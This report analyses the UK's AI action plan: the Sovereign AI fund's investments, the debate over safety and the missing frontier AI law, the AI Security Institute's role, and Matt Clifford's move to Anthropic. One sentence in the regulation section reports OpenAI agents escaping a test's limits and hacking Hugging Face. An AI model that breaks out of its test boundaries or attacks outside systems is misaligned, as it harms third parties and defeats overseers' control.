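Clifford wanted the unit to trade state support for a share of the profits and some influence over frontier AI, but in its first year it acted more like a research funder. It gave compute to MACE, a University of Cambridge model that simulates materials, and helped expand a fellowship run by Pillar VC and ARIA. It also gave £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset of molecular structures for AI drug discovery. The OpenBind grant was a sensible use of a small sum, since many companies can use the dataset.

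The venture fund opened in April 2026 with up to £500 million. James Wise, of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, leads it with Joséphine Kant, formerly of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), Wise says the fund invests "on commercial terms", generally making investments of £5 million to £10 million. Sovereign AI's website advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million, contracts and awards of up to £10 million, and access to national datasets.

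Companies backed by the fund can also hire from abroad more easily. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) describes visa decisions within one working day and a direct line to the Home Office when an application gets stuck. The fund covers visa costs, which the law firm puts at £3,000 to £14,000 a person.

The compute may be the most popular part of the offer. Each start-up can get up to a million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour on one AI chip). According to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), more than 200 applicants asked for 67 million hours in the first three months. Those requests would occupy all 5,448 chips in the Isambard-AI machine for about 17 months. The unit doubled the amount set aside for start-ups, but most applicants must still go without or get much less than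 they want.

Hiring venture capitalists to run a public fund creates a risk of conflicts of interest. They know the market, but they and their former firms may have backed the companies the fund invests in, and earlier investors gain when the state buys in at a higher price. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reports that the fund does not comment on the size of individual investments. Without those figures, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the public is getting a fair price.

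### What the fund has bought

By late November 2026 the fund had invested in at least eight companies. The first was Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure. At the launch, the UK government also promised supercomputer time to six other start-ups, and in return the unit got a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them. This is a cheap way for the state to share in the companies' gains, because it can wait to see which ones do well before investing.

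In July the fund joined a $450 million round for CuspAI, a Cambridge company that uses AI to discover materials, as Sovereign AI (2026) announced. UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* describes the chip designer OLIX as its fifth equity investment. Three more followed in November:

- **Potential Sciences** is developing AI for chemistry that learns from the laws of physics instead of laboratory data. Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) gives the size of the round only as eight figures. The company also gets time on the public supercomputers.
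- **Fractile**, another chip designer, raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The state-owned British Business Bank also invested.
- **Agon** builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI. It raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, as reported in Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

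An investment of £10 million, the fund's usual maximum, would buy less than 0.2% of Fractile but roughly 3% of Agon. Wise has defended the size of the investments by saying they can change a company's course. That may well be true of a young firm like Potential Sciences, but the government's £10 million would have made little difference to Fractile, whose other backers include CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company. Clifford had wanted the unit to accept scientific and technical risk early, when private investors are more hesitant. Koopman (2026), in *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog*, reports a similar complaint about state support for start-ups in general.

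John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, has since given the fund more money, though ministers have published two different figures. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put the increase at £60 million on 24 October, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) gave the same figure on Budget day four days later. The Cabinet Office put the increase at £140 million in its November announcement about Agon, without explaining the difference. The fund will also start investing in physical and industrial AI.

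### Could it produce a national champion?

Clifford wanted British companies "at the frontier", but the fund is far too small to create a rival to the leading American AI companies. The whole £500 million would cover about one funding round the size of Fractile's. City AM reports that the government had provided £456.5 million of the £20.2 billion raised by Britain's leading AI firms, so spending the entire fund would roughly double the state's contribution and still leave the state a minor investor. The unit seems to accept this, as it lists new AI models among its priorities but looks for approaches that "don't require hyperscaler budgets" (those of the largest cloud companies).

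A champion in a narrower field is much more plausible. Clifford also wrote of champions at "critical layers of the AI stack", and Fractile and OLIX could become important chip companies. The government may help them more as a customer than as a shareholder. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, which announced the government's £1.1 billion hardware plan in June 2026, includes a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel chips. That is fifteen times the fund's largest standard cheque, and a guaranteed order can also help a young chip company raise private money. Clifford had suggested this kind of commitment in recommendation 50.

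It is less clear how such companies would give Britain influence over frontier AI. In June 2026 the American government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and a small stake in a British chip designer would not have restored it. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports that George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, responded that he wants Britain to have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. He says his institute can't match the big laboratories' budgets but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. Such models could keep some essential services running during a cut-off, but they would not give Britain a say in how the most powerful systems are built.

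## Did the plan put the AI industry ahead of safety?

Clifford's plan favoured growth, as ministers had asked, but it took nothing away from existing safety work. The government is easier to accuse of putting industry ahead of safety, because it carried out most of the plan but never produced the law on frontier AI that Labour had promised.

### What Clifford wrote about safety

Two of the 50 recommendations are mainly about safety. In recommendation 23, Clifford asked the government to keep funding and expanding AISI, whose research covers model testing, the basic science of making AI safe, and society's resilience. He also wanted ministers to "act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". In recommendation 29, he asked for new tools for assurance (checking that an AI system works as its maker claims) and more grants for outside safety researchers.

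Clifford attached a condition to recommendation 23, writing that a top priority of any frontier regulation should be to preserve the trust and collaboration that AISI had built up. AISI could test unreleased models only because the companies let it, and a law that antagonised them might have led them to withdraw that access. But the condition also gives the companies leverage, since they can resist a rule by threatening to cooperate less. Clifford didn't ask for a legal right of access, which would reduce that leverage.

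Recommendations 25 to 28 concern the regulators of individual sectors, such as medicines and finance. Clifford wanted them to have more money for AI expertise, and guidance from their departments on enabling safe innovation. He also wanted more sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) for products such as drones and driverless cars. He suggested measures for the regulators' yearly reports on innovation, such as how quickly they published guidance and decided on licences, but he suggested no measure of harm prevented, such as by keeping a dangerous medical product off the market.

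As a fallback, the plan suggested a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials despite sector rules. This body would also take on the liability, so anyone injured in a trial could at least claim compensation. But the public would pay for it, and the developer would have less reason to be careful. The plan did suggest starting small, with specific applications.

In the plan, Clifford accepted that the government must protect people from the most significant risks of AI, but wrote that it should do so "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential".

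### The criticism and the defence

Heywood judged in January 2025 that the plan heavily favoured opportunities, and that seems right. Clifford proposed no binding duties on AI developers. He wrote little about harm to the public. He gave the interests of marginalised groups half a sentence in the section on regulation, and he treated job losses mostly as a matter of retraining. His main targets are for computing power, skilled workers and adoption, so the government could meet all of them while AI became more dangerous.

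The best defence of the plan is that ministers had intended to deal with safety elsewhere. A growth plan can reasonably leave out duties on developers if a separate law imposes them. Ministers asked Clifford, in his terms of reference, about opportunities. In the statement that set out the purpose of his review, the government also told Parliament that it would legislate to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models and put AISI on a statutory footing.

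Ministers also went further on frontier AI than Clifford had asked. In its reply to recommendation 23, DSIT said it would consult in spring 2025 on a law to protect the public from the critical risks of the next generation of models. It repeated that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. It didn't mention the central body with power to override sector rules. On paper, the government response was somewhat more cautious than the plan.

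Another defence is that safety and growth support each other, because people won't use AI they don't trust. DSIT called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth" in January 2026. This is a good argument for preventing failures the public can see, such as a chatbot giving patients bad advice. It gives a government much less reason to worry about a model that behaves dangerously in a laboratory, since customers may never hear about it.

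### The renamed institute

In February 2025, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had, and that the growth in Clifford's plan would be impossible without mitigating AI's risks. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained that the change muddled two distinct concepts. He is right that the two words differ in meaning. Security usually means protection against people who attack or misuse a system, while safety also covers harm the system does without anyone intending it.

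In practice, AISI has kept working on both. By January 2026 it had tested 30 frontier models, published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and set up an international project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. On 29 November 2026 it sent Burnham a letter warning about AI safety, and he read from it in an exchange transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI's scientists wrote that they were highly uncertain, but believed AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

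AISI's funding is also evidence against the idea that ministers weakened the institute. It got £240 million in the 2025 spending review, about half of what the Sovereign AI unit could spend. The October 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the Prime Minister's Office did not specify AISI's share.

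The government has committed much less money to tackling everyday harms from the AI systems that patients, borrowers and job applicants encounter. By January 2026 it had set aside £11 million for new assurance tools and two funds totalling £12.5 million to help regulators with AI and other innovation. Together these amount to about a tenth of AISI's £240 million. Clifford had asked the government to invest "significantly" in assurance.

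### Half-finished regulation

The government had met about three-quarters of the plan's actions by January 2026, but only half of those on regulation, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) also describes the regulatory work as partly finished.

This isn't good evidence that the plan put industry ahead of safety, because industry wanted some of the unfinished work. Copyright reform had stalled, DSIT was still working with regulators on sandboxes, and regulators had yet to publish their first plans for enabling AI innovation.

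More tellingly, the government acted sooner on a proposal to relax rules than on its promise to consult on new ones. Ministers had not replied to Clifford's idea of a central body that could override sector rules, but within a year DSIT had issued a call for evidence on something similar, an AI Growth Lab that would supervise the use of AI products "that current regulation hinders" across the whole economy. DSIT had explicitly promised a consultation on frontier AI legislation by spring 2025, but had still not begun one when it issued the call for evidence.

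### The promised frontier AI law

Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In June 2025 a DSIT minister told the House of Lords that the government remained committed to AI legislation. Seven months later, in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a Liberal Democrat peer pointed out that there was still no consultation or draft legislation.

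By May 2026 the government's answer had changed. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a minister who was asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. The minister replied that existing regulations already apply to AI at the point of use, and that ministers had taken new powers over chatbots. Point-of-use rules bind the hospital or bank that uses an AI system, but they do little about problems a model causes before anyone has bought it.

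In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that act by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of MPs, wrote to Narayan about the incident in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting rules applied and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient.

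The law firm Lewis Silkin suspects that Washington's caution about regulating AI discouraged other governments from doing so. It offers no direct evidence, but the timing fits. Clifford's plan is less likely to have caused the delay. He praised Britain's "pro-innovation" approach, but he also asked for quick clarity on frontier regulation, and ministers gave companies neither a law nor a clear statement that there wouldn't be one. Leaving the matter open for two years was bad for developers as well as for safety.

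Some supporters of light regulation also wanted a law. In a June 2026 debate, the Conservative peer Lord Harper praised AISI and cited Clifford's view that it leads the world, but still backed a short act requiring existing regulators to apply a set of AI principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This act would be much weaker than the law promised in Labour's manifesto, since it would work through sector regulators and not bind frontier developers directly.

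### Where ministers stand now

Burnham's government has neither announced nor ruled out a frontier AI law. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Byrne, who chairs the MPs' business and science committee, that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. Around the same time, Narayan was looking for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

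At the Labour conference, Narayan gave a stranger reason for waiting to legislate. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked John Buyers of the law firm CMS about the legal claim, and Buyers thought Narayan was overstating it. A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or licenses, and one that copies without permission will usually face a civil claim from the owners.

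Even if Narayan were right about the law, it would do little to protect Britain, because people there mostly use frontier models that companies train abroad. It is also an odd safeguard for this government to rely on, since Clifford's plan asked ministers to loosen the same copyright rules and build the missing data centres, and they are spending heavily on the data centres.

By 12 October Narayan sounded more willing to act. In his Imperial College London speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that he also told developers not to release a system whose risks they couldn't control. This was an appeal, since he had no power to stop a release.

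Narayan compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. He concluded that expert institutions matter as well as laws. But the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI, which has more than a hundred technical experts, needs AI companies to agree to give it access.

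AISI's invitations have been less secure than they look. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement issued on the day of the speech, Narayan (2026) told MPs that ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the American government to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, though some such talks would still have been needed because the leading companies are mostly American.

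The same statement shows that the government prefers, for now, to work through a bill already in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Narayan said he was considering how to strengthen its protections against AI-driven attacks and loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses. He also promised a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and more use of AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two trials had already found and dealt with 1,352 such weaknesses in 18 departments.

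Byrne's committee wanted much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including that AISI has no statutory right to see models, developers have no general duty to report incidents, and ministers cannot halt a release. The committee recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, targeted laws and an international convention. Like DSIT, the MPs argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, but they used the argument to call for new laws.

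On 30 November, Burnham adopted several of the committee's aims when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. He wanted humans to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check their safety work. But he plans to pursue these aims through an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In the meantime, he has asked the companies to be transparent.

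An international deal makes sense because the technology mostly comes from America and China, and no British law could control what a Californian laboratory does, but that is a poor reason to have no domestic law at all. Burnham did promise to pass the cyber bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the company that built the agent would still have no general duty to report what it knew.

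### Clifford's interests and his move to Anthropic

Clifford was an investor when he wrote the plan. His firm, Entrepreneur First, backs start-ups, and several of his recommendations would help them, such as payments for bidding in government competitions. He had declared his outside interests and kept them while he advised Starmer, under conditions set by DSIT, Kyle's department. The potential conflict was real, but a government that wants advice from someone who knows how AI companies start will usually find that person has a financial stake in them. DSIT had also asked for the plan to support a competitive British AI industry.

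The more serious dispute came after Clifford had left Downing Street. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it had hired him as managing director of international affairs. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, describes the job as handling the company's relations with governments outside North America, including the British government, which he used to advise. Clifford planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, the public research funder.

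Officials had known of Clifford's plans for a month. According to a letter to Onwurah from the science minister, McDonald (2026), they learned of them on 31 July and assessed whether he could stay. In August they agreed safeguards with the department's most senior official. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company.

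In the 4 September House of Commons letter that raised the OpenAI incident, Onwurah also called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too large to manage by recusal. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. Onwurah said on the day of the announcement that questions remained, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports.

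Clifford said he was leaving so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, and Stan notes that the same facts fit both accounts. Clifford also insisted that nobody had asked him to resign, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026). Even if nobody did, Onwurah's letter could still have made his position very difficult.

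Clifford agreed to stay on as ARIA's chair during a handover. openDemocracy says the handover would last six months, but McDonald's letter gives an end date of 6 November, two months after the resignation. The department added stricter safeguards for this period: ARIA could not partner with Anthropic, Clifford could not use his position to raise the company's profile, and ARIA had to report to officials every fortnight. McDonald was confident these were enough, but also asked officials to look at strengthening the department's process for handling conflicts of interest.

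Keeping him as permanent chair would have been a mistake. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so an effective recusal would have kept him out of a large part of its business. Recusal also doesn't stop a person from using what they already know. openDemocracy points out that ARIA's chair can see confidential information about British companies, and that Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026. A rule against using such information is hard to enforce because an outsider can't easily tell what prompted an acquisition.

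openDemocracy's larger complaint is that the move makes a joke of British independence in AI. British start-ups will now compete for government contracts against a company whose lobbyist knows every senior politician and official who matters, and he got to know them while acting as the start-ups' champion. Clifford had explained the move by saying that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for real agency over how AI is used. That has no bearing on the point about access. His contacts are valuable to Anthropic whatever its values are.

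The move is less of a reversal than openDemocracy suggests. Clifford's plan always combined independence with close ties to American laboratories. He wanted national champions, but he also wanted Britain to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", and he listed Anthropic's London office among the country's strengths. The Sovereign AI unit also doesn't depend on him, and has kept investing since he left.

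None of this is evidence that private interest shaped the plan. Onwurah's letter concerns his role at ARIA and makes no allegation about the 50 recommendations, which he had finished about twenty months before Anthropic announced his job. The terms of reference offer a simpler explanation for the plan's tilt towards industry. The ministers' diaries are a better place to look for signs of industry influence on the government. Spotlight on Corruption counted 137 businesses and no environmental groups in the diaries' records of meetings about data centres.
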